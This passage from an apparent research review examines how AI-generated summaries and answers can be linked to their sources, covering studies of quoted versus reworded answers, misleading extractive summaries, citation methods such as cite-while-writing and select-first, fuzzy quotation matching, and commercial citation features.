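In two early rounds, workers also gave quoted answers different average scores depending on which other systems were included, so the researchers collected all the ratings again with the seven systems together. The scale itself counted against quotations, because an answer had to be concise to earn a 3 for usefulness. Workers judged only whether an answer seemed useful, so none of these ratings measures correctness.

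### Different questions, different costs

The problems with quoted answers depended on the kind of question. For questions that needed several steps, over half of the lower-rated quoted answers gave the facts but not the conclusion. For example, one question asked whether the directors of *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* came from the same country. The quoted version described both films and both directors in four sentences but didn't say whether the countries were the same. The paraphrased version had the same fault, since a paraphrase can't add a conclusion that no source states. The entailed version was a single sentence that began with "No".

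A system that also draws the conclusion can make mistakes in that step. One entailed answer to a similar question, about two places, began "Yes, Vavan and Kukuyevka are not located in the same country". Gemini gave the birth years of two directors, 1956 and 1937, and named the one born in 1956 as the older. Quotations would have left the conclusion to the reader, who might well have got it right.

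The main problem with the medical answers was length. When someone with diabetes asked how often to check their blood sugar, the quoted answer used nine quotations and described the needle, the test strip and the meter. Paraphrasing did not help because it had to keep all of that. The entailed version cut the answer to four sentences, but it also changed a statement that patients will get a test at least twice a year into an instruction to get one. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this kind of change as broadening a conclusion.

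Quotation reduced usefulness the least in medicine, where only 19% of the quoted answers fell short of the top usefulness rating, compared with 26% to 31% in the other sets. WebMD already writes for patients, so its sentences need little rewording.

Explanations for children improved at every step from quoted to paraphrased to entailed. Few sources are written for eight-year-olds, and 72% of the lower-rated quoted answers in this set had an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral" and "synodical". Many adults have the same difficulty with medical or legal documents, and can match a quotation to its source in seconds without understanding either.

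Awkward joins were the main cause of poor fluency. One quoted answer explained that there would be no further *Divergent* film "as 'Ascendent, but the film never saw the light of day'". The sentence is ungrammatical but easy to check, and a writer freer to choose where to cut the quotation could have fixed the grammar.

Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations when mistakes would have serious consequences and the source is already in a suitable form, such as when a lawyer reads case documents or a doctor reads a patient's history. For brainstorming and creative writing, they recommend the abstractive level. The hardest cases are those where mistakes would have serious consequences but the reader needs simpler language, such as when patients read their medical records. For these, they suggest paraphrased or entailed text, checked by an expert. They also propose quoting only the most important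 statements and rewording the rest, but they did not test this.

People's preferences roughly fit this division. The researchers surveyed 200 people, spread evenly over four generations, and analysed the answers of those who had used both search engines and chatbots. Respondents preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, and chatbots without citations for research-intensive tasks with lower stakes. They valued search engines for the variety of sources, the reliability of the answers, and knowing where information came from, and chatbots for convenience and personal answers. Many chatbots now search the web and link to sources, so these preferences may have changed since the survey.

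### From answers to summaries

Some of these drawbacks should be smaller in a summary. A summary need not answer a yes-or-no question, so a missing conclusion matters less. The systems that worked from sources gave no answer to 44 of 300 search questions, mostly because the search had found nothing suitable. A summarizer never has that problem because it is given its source. Length may be a bigger drawback, however, because a summary is meant to be shorter than its source, and quotations can't be condensed.

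The models' age affects some results more than others. Several generations of newer models have followed GPT-4 and the 2024 version of Gemini, and they probably join quotations more smoothly and cite more accurately. The extra checking time is less likely to have disappeared, because people compare two wordings no faster than they did in 2024.

### Is a quick check a good one?

Worledge and colleagues timed workers' judgements but did not plant errors to see how many the workers caught. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether citations help readers detect hallucinations. The workers also made mistakes when judging quoted answers. They rejected 16 citations for supporting nothing in the sentence, but the researchers agreed with only three of those rejections after reviewing them.

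A later experiment shows why speed alone can mislead. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check details that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. Each person had only one aid: the full article, three paragraphs that software had selected from it, or another model's explanation of why the detail was right or wrong.

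| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Details accepted (about 70% were right) | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 4.3 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 4.5 |

Original paragraphs cut checking time by 28% compared with the full article, and the explanation cut it further. Rewording slowed the crowd workers in the other study because they had to compare the reworded text with a source. People given an explanation had no source text, so they could only decide whether to believe it. They accepted far too much, including many of the wrong details. Faster checking is therefore a benefit only if people's judgements stay as good.

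The same experiment shows that usefulness ratings can be misleading. People found the explanation significantly more useful than the full article, although it made them worse at catching wrong details. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, also found that people's trust in an answer did not always match its quality. The higher ratings for reworded answers in the five-level study may reflect gains in clarity, but they could also reflect how convincing fluent text is.

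Other recent measurements suggest that readers can save some checking time even when the text doesn't keep to the source's wording. *HoT* (2025) presents a method in which a model marks the facts in a question that its answer relies on. People judged 240 answers, half with the facts highlighted and half with the marks removed. They spent about 47 seconds per answer with the highlights, nearly 25% less than without them. This comparison isolates the effect of marking better than comparing quotation with paraphrase does, because adding quotation marks usually means changing the words too.

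The order of the evidence matters too. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people checked claims against sentences that a language model had either ranked by importance or selected without ranking. With ranked evidence, they read 2.48 sentences on average and reached the right verdict 94% of the time, compared with 3.85 sentences and 74% with unranked evidence. The claims needed only 1.88 sentences on average, so ranking removed most of the unnecessary reading. The researchers measured reading in sentences rather than time, but a summary that put its most relevant quotation first might save time in the same way.

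None of these studies repeats the five-level comparison with current models. In the nearest follow-up by one of the original researchers, Worledge reports a controlled study in which more than 65 law students reviewed debt collection cases. An assistant that cited the case filings reduced their errors on legal requirements by over 40% and their review time by 25%. The assistant also recommended judgments, so the citations may account for only part of these improvements.

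## Can a summary made only of quotations mislead?

A summary made only of quotations can mislead. Copying a sentence word for word keeps its names and figures intact, but its meaning often depends on the sentences around it, and a summary leaves most of those out. In a study first posted in 2022, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this causes problems. They collected 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made of 100 news articles. Two annotators read each summary beside its article, with the copied text underlined, and found at least one problem in 484 of the summaries, or 30.3%.

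### Five kinds of problem

One of the articles described an Indian army team's plan to collect some of the thousands of pounds of rubbish that climbers have left on Mount Everest. It also mentioned that more than 200 people had died attempting the climb. One system, which built its summary from pieces of sentences, copied "More than 200 climbers have died", dropped the rest of that sentence, and added "to clean up the trash" from a sentence about earlier clean-ups. The result suggests that the climbers died collecting rubbish, although every word is in the article.

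Another system copied whole sentences, but its summary was still misleading. In the article, the army team is going because of the rubbish, which is described just before the words "That's why". The summary left out the part about the rubbish, so "That's why" followed the sentence about climbers failing to reach the top. This makes the team seem to be going because the climbers failed.

Zhang and colleagues sorted such problems into five types. Coreference is the link between a word or phrase like "that", "she" or "the company" and what it refers to. Discourse, as they use the term, is the connection between sentences or parts of sentences, often marked by a word like "but" or "also".

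| Problem | What happens in the summary | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "they" refers to the wrong thing | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has nothing clear to refer to | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | Two pieces join into a connection that the source does not make | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | A piece lacks the text that it continues or needs | 171 (10.7%) |
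| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression in some other way | 79 (4.9%) |

The percentages add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries had several problems.

A summary of an article about a steak-eating contest is an example of the last type. Pairs of football players and pairs of wrestlers competed against a 124-pound woman, who beat them easily. The summary kept the sentences about the "hulking" players and wrestlers, the contest that "wasn't even close", and the 13 pounds of steak. It left out the woman, so a reader would naturally assume that the big men won.

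### False, ambiguous or slanted

Only the two "incorrect" types make a summary misstate its source. They account for 81 of the 578 problems in the table, or 14%. The two "incomplete" types account for 418, or 72%, and leave the reader unsure what the summary means. For example, if Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple, "He eats an apple" is true or false depending on who "he" is. In the remaining 79 problems (14%), the source fully supports the selected text, but the selection still misleads.

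At most 5.1% of the extractive summaries therefore contained a false reference or connection. In earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues, about 30% of abstractive summaries of articles from the same news collection did not follow from those articles. The 30.3% reported for extractive summaries is less suitable for this comparison because it includes many milder problems. Copying prevented most false statements, at least among the systems of that time.

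The distinction between ambiguous and false is not always clear, though. One summary ended with the fragment "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". The annotators marked it as incomplete because the original sentence continued "born in the U.S." But that sentence began "Early news reports said", and the article later explained that the reports were wrong, since quintuplet girls had been born in San Antonio in 1959. The summary therefore stated as fact a claim that the article corrected.

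The 30.3% also depends on which systems Zhang and colleagues included. Two of the 16 were "oracles", which choose the sentences or fragments that share the most words with a human-written summary. Oracles can't be used in practice because they need the human summary first, yet these two produced 167 of the 578 problems. Copying the first three sentences of each article caused the fewest problems, five in 100 summaries, compared with 104 for the oracle that joined fragments. Consecutive sentences keep their connections, and news articles usually put the main points first. Copying the opening would work badly on a meeting transcript or a trial report.

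### A detector for broken connections

Many programs that score faithfulness check each statement in a summary against the source, so a copied sentence passes almost automatically. Zhang and colleagues measured how well five existing scores correlated with the number of types of problem their annotators found in a summary. Four had correlations between −0.04 and 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The best, BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words in context, reached 0.37.

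They then built ExtEval, a detector that adds up four separate checks:

- **Wrong references.** A program groups the words that refer to the same thing, first in the article and then in the summary. ExtEval flags a word that changes groups.
- **Missing references.** ExtEval flags anyone or anything that the summary introduces as "he" or "the man" but that the article had mentioned earlier.
- **Broken connections.** It flags a word such as "but" if the neighbouring sentence it needs is missing, and a fragment if the previous part of its sentence is missing.
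- **Slant.** It compares the average emotional tone of the summary with that of the article.

ExtEval's correlation with the annotators' judgements was 0.54. It did best on problems of incompleteness, which leave visible traces such as a stray "but". Its check for slant correlated only weakly (0.14) with the misleading selections. Its check for wrong references was right in 28 of its 32 warnings but missed more than half of the errors.

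The overall figure may also be too high, because the researchers drew the list of linking words from the same summaries they used to test ExtEval. On extracts from four systems in a separate collection, ExtEval's correlation with experts' ratings fell to 0.10, slightly below BERTScore's 0.13. But those experts were rating only factual consistency, and copied sentences are rarely inconsistent with their source, so this second test may be too narrow to measure how well ExtEval works.

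### Do current models choose better?

All 16 systems predate today's large language models. A current model can read a whole article and choose sentences that fit together, so it probably leaves fewer pronouns without antecedents. But no study seems to have had people label the five types in extracts chosen by current models, so the present rate is unknown.

Automatic scores don't fill this gap. *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023) judged ChatGPT's choice of sentences by word overlap with human summaries and by ratings from language models. High overlap doesn't mean a summary won't mislead, since the oracles in the earlier study had the highest overlap and the most problems. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), extractive summaries had the best average score from MiniCheck, a program that measures how well a document supports a summary, but MiniCheck would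 probably give the steak summary a high score too.

The closest recent evidence comes from tasks other than summarization. In the quoted answers that Worledge and colleagues got from GPT-4, loss of context was the only reason a citation failed to support its sentence. One answer about the Indian constitution quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The statement is correct, but the cited page offered it only as an option in a multiple-choice question. A wrong option quoted the same way would have looked just as well supported.

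Newer models still join separate passages. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to find hospitals that use particular software and to support each finding with one unbroken passage copied from a web page. In about one in eleven quotations, the model joined two passages and dropped the text between them. The rate was 6% when it reported one finding per page and 15% when it reported four to seven. Most of the gaps were only a few characters long, so few are likely to have changed the meaning as drastically as the Everest summary did. Software can repair these quotations by restoring the page's full text from the start of the first passage to the end of the last.

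A more basic problem arises when software scores each sentence separately. Suppose that a system has room for two sentences from the invented knee trial. It scores the sentence on significance highest, the one on nausea second and the one with the percentages third. It would then produce:

> The difference was not statistically significant. Nausea was more common on the drug.

The reader can't tell what differed. The percentages and the sentence on significance would have worked better together, but nothing in a system that adds up separate scores favors that pair.

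*Relevant but Incomplete* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in six programs that shorten documents to about 30% of their length before a language model reads them. On 184 questions whose answers required two linked facts, the programs kept the sentence with the answer but deleted the one needed to understand it in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the program. In one example, a program kept a mention of Tim DuBois and a statement that Southwest City is in McDonald County, but deleted the fact that DuBois was born in Southwest City.

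Shortened versions of 80 long documents each mentioned at least one person or thing without the sentence that introduced it. This is a crude test, because many names need no introduction. But the missing text did affect Qwen3-8B, a small model. It answered 29% of one set of affected questions correctly from the shortened text, and 58% after Hu and colleagues put back the missing paragraph and cut less useful ones to make room. They did not test whether people have the same trouble.

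### What a link leaves out

Links from a summary to its source are attached to words in the summary, so no link leads to a fact the summary omits. In the quote-anchored summary of the knee trial, readers can use the link to confirm the two percentages, but it does not point them to the sentence on significance.

A summary made only of quotations can mislead if it takes them out of context. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) call a headline quotation "contextomized" if it takes words out of context and changes what the speaker meant. They note that quotation marks catch the eye and suggest reliable sourcing. A misleading quotation in a summary may therefore seem more trustworthy than the same claim in plain text.

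Not every omission misleads. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) presents a test set of news previews that can mislead by omission. It includes only stories whose previews need background, such as why an event happened or what may follow, and excludes simple announcements of dates or places. In the knee trial, leaving out the number of patients would change little for most readers.

### Putting the context back

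The simplest remedy is to show the text around each quotation, but how much this helps depends on the source. According to *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents* (2023), the title and surrounding paragraph are enough to understand 80% to 90% of passages from Wikipedia. For passages from scientific papers, the surrounding paragraph alone was enough in only 20.8% of cases, and in 14.8% the necessary context was in another paper. Hu and colleagues found that broken references in long documents were on average 89 sentences away from the first mention of the person or thing they referred to. Showing one sentence on either side of the quotation would have missed most of these first mentions.

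Reading more of the page can make a large difference, at least for a model. Duran and colleagues had a model read the whole page whenever a quotation did not name both the hospital and the product. On a test set of 266 pages, their system then kept 81% of the correct findings, up from 36%, and slightly fewer of the findings it kept were wrong. In a separate test, the model accepted 162 of 176 true findings when it read only the page, but 141 when it also saw the quotation, perhaps because a weak quotation distracts from the better evidence around it.

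Another approach, called decontextualisation, is to rewrite each extracted sentence so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "he" with a name. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) notes that earlier methods still left some references unclear and some background missing. Rewriting also loses part of the benefit of copying, because the reader has to check every inserted word. Zhang and colleagues used a simple program to replace the 28 wrong references that ExtEval had found, and it corrected 16 of them.

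### Showing what is missing

A display can reveal an omission from a different part of the document only if it starts from the source and shows what the summary does not cover. This is easier with extracts than with reworded summaries, because software can mark every sentence that the summary did not copy. But a good summary leaves out most of its source, so deciding which of the marked sentences matter is the difficult part.

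Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model to make that decision for hospital records. The model learned from 3,500 hospital stays which note sentences doctors had covered in their own summaries. Given a new stay and a machine-written summary, it picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to cover. A language model then checks whether each one is in the summary, and the system displays those that are not.

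Two doctors each reviewed 250 of these sentences, ten for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor judged 141 to be meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 71. When a language model chose the important sentences instead, the figures were 83 and 17. Nobody knows how many omissions the system missed, because checking would have meant reading about 580 sentences per hospital stay. Since the system learned from doctors' habits, it may also overlook facts that doctors tend to leave out. A patient without a doctor's training would find it harder to judge which of the displayed sentences matter.

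Karkehabadi and colleagues test for one omission at a time. They change a single fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83 at telling summaries that included a fact from matching ones that omitted it. However, harmless rewording of the source also changes the probability, and the scores were only 0.59 to 0.62 after an adjustment for this. Someone also has to name the fact first, so the method can't find an omission that nobody suspects.

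People can also compare two summaries. The interface in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) shows two summaries of a witness's testimony side by side, matches the facts in them, and links each fact to its source. A lawyer can see at once which facts appear in only one summary, but the comparison does not show facts that both omit.

Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, avoid the problem by keeping all the text. Their program prints less important words in lighter shades of grey, so that the dark words form a shortened text and the rest stays legible. In a study with 18 people, readers of the shaded text scored higher on comprehension questions than readers of plain text and finished in roughly eight minutes instead of nine. The passages were only about 450 words long, so the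 benefit may not carry over to a long report. The study also did not test whether readers notice a qualification printed in grey.

### One click away

One argument for quotations is that these errors are easier to catch than errors in reworded text, because the reader can click through to the original sentence. This is plausible for many of the problems that Zhang and colleagues counted. A "they" that refers to nobody, or a summary that begins with "But", is an obvious sign that something is missing, and the reader can follow the link to look for it.

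A false connection or a slanted selection often reads smoothly and gives the reader no reason to check the source. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) describe how one of them searched Google for the chance of having twins at different ages. Google displayed a word-for-word extract from a web page, with rates of roughly 5% to 7% for women over 35. She had expected older mothers to have more twins, and the extract seemed to confirm it. She saw only after clicking through to the page that the figures applied to women using assisted reproduction, and that the rate given for women under 35 was even higher.

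In a second search, about folate in pregnancy, two extracts recommended doses that differed by a factor of ten. This time she had an obvious reason to look further, and she found that the higher dose was for women at higher risk of having a baby with a neural tube defect. If Google had shown only one of the extracts, she would not have had that warning. Both examples come from one researcher, so they show how relying on readers to click through to the source can fail, but not how often it does.

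Nobody seems to have tested the reply directly by giving people misleading extracts with working links and counting how many they catch. The closest experiment, by Irons and colleagues, compared a full article with a few paragraphs selected from it, but its participants were looking for wrong details, not accurate sentences that mislead.

The annotators who labelled the 1,600 summaries were better equipped than ordinary readers to spot misleading selections, because they were trained in language processing, had the full article in front of them and had been told to look for problems. They still often disagreed. Of the 149 summaries that at least one annotator marked as misleading, both marked only 79, even after each had reconsidered the cases that only the other had marked.

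## How can each sentence be linked to its source passage?

A link from a summary sentence to its source helps only if the system has picked the right passage. Some systems pick the passage before the model starts writing, some while it writes, and some after it finishes. Others restrict what the model can write, by returning only copied passages or by having software fill in the facts.

| Method | What goes in | What the reader gets | Typical failure |
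|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing | Numbered passages | Sentences with passage numbers | The number points to the wrong passage |
| Find support afterwards | A finished text and its sources | Each sentence with its closest match | The match shares the topic but not the claim |
| Select first, then write | Source documents | Sentences with the short passages behind them | Details slip in from just outside the passages |
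| Copy only | A question and source documents | Copied passages | Useful passages are missing, or useless ones appear |
| Fill in from data | A table or similar record | Text with figures that link to their fields | The field is wrong, or the words around it are |

### Citing while writing

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, set out a simple procedure for answering questions with citations:

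1. Software splits a large collection, such as Wikipedia, into passages of 100 words.
2. A search program finds the 100 passages closest to the question.
3. The model receives the top five, each with a number, and two examples of a well-cited answer.
4. The model writes its answer and puts up to three passage numbers after each sentence.

The model generates a passage number like any other word, so the number may not match the passage that contains the fact. In an automated test for entailment, ChatGPT's citations fully supported 73.6% of its sentences on one set of questions and 51.1% on questions from a Reddit forum, which needed longer explanations. Human judges reached similar figures on a sample of the answers.

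Gao and colleagues improved the citations without changing the model by generating four answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest automatic citation coverage. In the human ratings, coverage rose from 74.7% to 79.3%. The automatic score rose about twice as much, partly because they had used it to select the answers. When they shortened the passages to fit ten instead of five, the answers contained more of the correct facts, but coverage fell to 68.9%, probably because the shortened passages had lost some of the details.

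These results are for 2023 models, and newer ones probably cite better, but researchers still use the test. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts nine studies that reused it. A weakness of the procedure is that it relies on the model to follow the citation format in its instructions. *C²-Cite* (2026) presents a way to train a model to connect each citation marker more closely with the content it refers to.

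### Finding support afterwards

Gao and colleagues also tried adding citations after ChatGPT had answered from memory, using a search program to attach the most similar passage to each sentence. Citation coverage on the first set of questions dropped from 73.6% to 26.7%. The answers were often good, and on two of the three sets of questions they scored higher on correctness than answers written from passages. But many correct sentences did not resemble any passage the search had found, and the program attached the nearest one anyway.

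Much of that drop probably comes from writing without the sources, which a summarizer always has, rather than from adding the links late. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), Google's Gemini summarized sets of news articles, and a system then searched the articles for support. For each summary sentence, the system wrote questions about its content, found short paragraphs that might answer them, and compared the answers with the sentence. It kept paragraphs that contradicted the sentence as well as those that supported it, which is useful to someone looking for errors. In an automatic test, 67.8% of the sentences were fully supported. Two versions of the paper's own method, which selects passages before writing the summary, scored 72.8% and 79.5% with shorter citations.

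*Where did you get that?* tested two ways of finding support for sentences in human-written news summaries. One estimated entailment, meaning whether one sentence follows from another. The other used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. Analysts preferred the passages found with embeddings. Showing three possible source sentences also seemed to work better than showing one with its neighbours.

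The same team then made linking easier by having software extract important sentences and GPT-3.5 rewrite them as a readable paragraph. Analysts found full support more often for these summaries than for ones GPT-3.5 wrote directly from the documents. On news and cybersecurity reports, at least 74% of the sentences had full support, compared with 58.9% on a rougher collection of posts and articles about disasters. The comparison with directly written summaries is biased towards the rewritten extracts, because for the news summaries the program searched only the extract, typically about five sentences long, and showed the analysts three of them.

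In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) used four datasets to compare adding citations during writing with adding them afterward. They found a consistent trade-off between how much of the text had citations and how often the citations were correct. With either approach, the quality of the citations depended mainly on the search for sources.

### Choosing the passages first

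Slobodkin and colleagues make the selection of passages part of the writing process:

1. **Select.** The model copies important passages from the documents, about 200 words in total for a summary. Software looks up each passage in the source and discards any that it can't find.
2. **Group.** The model sorts the passages into ordered groups, one for each sentence it will write.
3. **Write.** The model writes one sentence from each group, taking the earlier sentences into account. The passages in the group become the sentence's citations.

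In the invented knee trial, the model might select the percentages, the sentence on significance and the sentence on nausea. It could group the first two and write, "Slightly more patients improved on the drug than on placebo, but the gap could easily be due to chance." A reader who followed the citation would see both passages. The sentence on nausea would form a second group, which the model would use to write a separate sentence.

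Taking the earlier sentences into account makes the text flow better. In a comparison of 113 sentences written with and without this context, about 30% were more cohesive with it. Without it, one answer gave the length of the Ohio River in two consecutive sentences.

Six crowd workers then compared a version of this method, in which the model groups and writes in a single step, with Gao and colleagues' procedure. Gemini wrote all the texts. The main difference for the workers was that the older procedure cited whole documents, while the new one cited short passages.

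| Text | Method | Sentences fully supported | Checking time | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Cite while writing | 89.3% | 47 seconds | 4.7 |
| Summaries | Select first | 79.9% | 22 seconds | 4.9 |
| Answers | Cite while writing | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 4.9 |
| Answers | Select first | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 4.9 |

Checking time fell by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers, probably because the workers had much less to read. The cited text for each summary sentence averaged 844 tokens (words or pieces of words) with whole documents and 75 with selected passages. Slobodkin and colleagues describe their citations as 45 times shorter, which matches their figures for answers, but the citations for summaries were about 11 times shorter.

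The share of fully supported summary sentences fell partly because every detail in a sentence that cites one passage has to be in that passage, while a sentence that cites a whole article can be supported by any part of it. The model also saw the text around the selected passages while it wrote, so it could take a name or date from a neighbouring sentence that wasn't part of the citation. For example, workers rated a summary sentence about "Obama's campaign finance report" as only partly supported. The cited passage called it "the president's".

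About 42% of the 109 sentences that the workers judged unsupported had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited passage or in an adjacent one. These sentences may well be faithful to the source even though their citations are too short. Short citations don't explain the other 58%. Extending each passage to the end of its sentence raised the automatic support score for summaries only from 72.8% to 75.0%, compared with 88.7% for whole documents.

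Support increased for answers, however. The researchers do not explain the difference, but most answers had at most three sentences, so there were fewer passages to combine. The older procedure also left about 27% of its answer sentences without a citation, while the new one gave every sentence a citation. Agreement among the workers was only fair, so small differences between the methods may not mean much.

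A reader who finds that a passage doesn't support a sentence can still open the full document. The 22 seconds probably don't include doing so, because the workers only had to judge the citation. If the times are per sentence, and the reader spends another 47 seconds on each of the 20% of sentences without full support, the average comes to about 31 seconds, still a third less than with whole documents. However, the computer takes about 50 seconds to produce a summary instead of nine.

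### Copying and nothing else

A system that only copies passages has no reworded claims to link to a source. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) used one such system, the open-source program VerbatimRAG, to answer questions from over 114,000 research papers on language technology. The program splits each paper into chunks along section boundaries and finds the five chunks closest to a question. A second program, the extractor, marks the words in each chunk that help answer the question, and the reader sees only those words.

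The extractor can be a large language model that writes out the relevant passages, but then software has to check that it copied them correctly. Recski and colleagues also trained a much smaller model that labels each word or word piece in the chunk as relevant or not. It can't invent text because it doesn't write any. It could skip a word in the middle of a sentence, but the system joins marked passages that are no more than 20 characters apart, so if the model skipped only "not", the word would be restored.

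The result can still be a poor answer, even though the researchers call it "hallucination-free". They tested the extractors on 100 question-and-chunk pairs in which they had marked the relevant text themselves. About 65% of the words the small model selected were marked, and it found about 45% of all the marked words. Its combined score on these two measures was 53.6 out of 100, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model.

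In 53 of the 100 pairs, the chunk contained nothing relevant, so the right answer was to return nothing. The small model returned nothing for 60 chunks, while one large model did so for only 35. One question, for example, was how many training examples remained after researchers reduced a hate speech dataset. One chunk described such a dataset in detail but did not mention any reduction. Four of the extractors still returned passages from it, including some about the dataset's size. A reader could easily have mistaken one of those accurate figures for the answer.

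It isn't always clear which passages are relevant. For one question, the annotators kept a single sentence from a 4,700-character chunk and about three quarters of another chunk. The test has only 20 different questions and no full measure of agreement between annotators, so it can't reliably detect small differences between extractors.

### Filling in facts from a table

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, have the model write the prose while software fills in the facts. Their method, SymGen, needs data with named fields. For the knee trial, the data might include a field called `drug.improved` with the value 61 and one called `placebo.improved` with the value 55. The model would write:

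> Pain fell in {drug.improved}% of patients on the drug and {placebo.improved}% on placebo.

Software then replaces each field name with its value. When readers move the cursor over "61", they see which field it came from. The model can't mistype the number, but it can choose the wrong field or write something false around the right one. For example, "The drug was significantly better, at {drug.improved}%" would display the correct figure in a false sentence. A field name that doesn't exist appears as "undefined", which happened in up to 4% of the texts in some tests.

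The researchers checked 20 summaries of basketball games, written from tables of statistics, to see how often the model chose the right field. More than 99% of the references were correct with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also added links afterwards by searching the tables for each value in the text, but only 35% to 46% of those links were correct. A value such as 30 can appear in several fields, and searching for it doesn't show which one the sentence is about. A short quotation that occurs several times in a document causes the same problem.

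In a user study, 60 people each checked four game summaries, two with links and two without. Some summaries contained a planted error. People were equally likely to identify errors with or without links, but with links they decided 20% faster on average. They also felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier.

The way the researchers planted the errors may explain why the links didn't help people find more of them. They replaced one field with another whose value was within two of the correct value, so the link still worked and the number in the text matched the one in the table. Readers could notice the mistake only by seeing that the number belonged to, say, the wrong player. AIhub's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024) also warns that a model could cite the wrong field without the reader noticing.

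At that time SymGen worked only with tables and similar data, though its developers hoped to extend it to ordinary text. To use it on a trial report, someone would first have to put the results into a table, and any mistake in the table would also appear in the summary.

### Matching a quotation to its source

When a model types out a quotation, software can check the wording and find where it came from. A typical procedure has four steps:

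1. Make trivial differences disappear from both texts. Treat curly and straight quotation marks alike, reduce repeated spaces to one, ignore capital letters, and rejoin words that a line break has split.
2. Search the source for the exact quotation. If it appears once, record the position. If it appears several times, use the surrounding text to choose.
3. If the quotation contains a marked ellipsis, split it there and look for the parts in the same order, not too far apart.
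4. If this also fails, use fuzzy matching. Compare the quotation with stretches of the source of about the same length, score the similarity, and accept the best match if it is above a set threshold.

The last step allows for small differences, such as a scanning error, but it can also let through a change that reverses the meaning. Suppose that the source says:

> The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

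The model leaves out "not", but nine of the ten words in the source sentence still match in the right order, so the quotation scores 90%. A scanning error that garbled "groups" would get the same score, although it would be harmless. Counting characters instead of words makes the problem worse. A common formula doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two texts, which here gives 2 × 67 ÷ (71 + 67), or about 97%.

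The same omission can occur with an ellipsis. "The difference between the two groups was … statistically significant" passes the third step because both parts are in the source. The reader can at least see that words are missing, and a good display would show them on request.

Slobodkin and colleagues avoided fuzzy matches by discarding any passage their software couldn't find, which risked losing good passages with small copying errors. For the smaller models they trained themselves, they prevented such errors by using software to block, at each step of writing, any continuation that would create a sequence of words absent from the source. A model under this restriction would have trouble dropping "not" from the example, because "was statistically" does not appear in the source.

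*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from research papers instead of summarizing them. SCILIRE uses fuzzy matching to compare each extracted value with the paper, and shows the strength of the match on a graded scale. On request, it also shows the three most relevant paragraphs, with the matching words in bold. In the example above, the missing "not" would barely lower the match score, but it would stand out a little in the source paragraph as a plain word among bold ones.

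The simplest protection is to use a fuzzy match only to find the passage, and then print the source's own words. This would restore the "not", much as the software that Duran and colleagues used restored the gaps in joined quotations. If the model had introduced the quotation with "The drug clearly worked", anyone who read both the introduction and the quotation could then see the contradiction.

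### Links in current products

Anthropic offers a citation feature to companies that build software on its Claude models. The feature splits documents into sentences before Claude processes them. Claude then cites those sentences in its response, and each citation contains the quoted text and its location. For plain text, the location is a range of character positions, such as 20 to 36 for "The sky is blue." For PDFs, it is a page number. Developers can also divide a document into their own blocks, and the citation then gives the block.

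According to Anthropic's guide for developers, Claude can cite several sentences together but never less than one. A citation from plain text therefore can't drop a qualification such as "not" from the middle of a sentence, though it can still leave out an important sentence next to it. Anthropic also doesn't charge for the quoted text as model output, which suggests that software copies it from the document and the model can't mistype it.

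The feature doesn't guarantee that every statement has a citation. Anthropic's documentation tells developers who use it to extract data to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither. A prompt that asks only for JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few citations or none. The feature also can't cite images, so it can't link to a result that appears only in a chart.

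Bölücü and colleagues report that Google's NotebookLM and the research assistants Elicit and SciSpace also cite paragraphs or sentences. A correct link shows that the passage exists, but the reader still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

### The passage that supports a claim and the passage the model used

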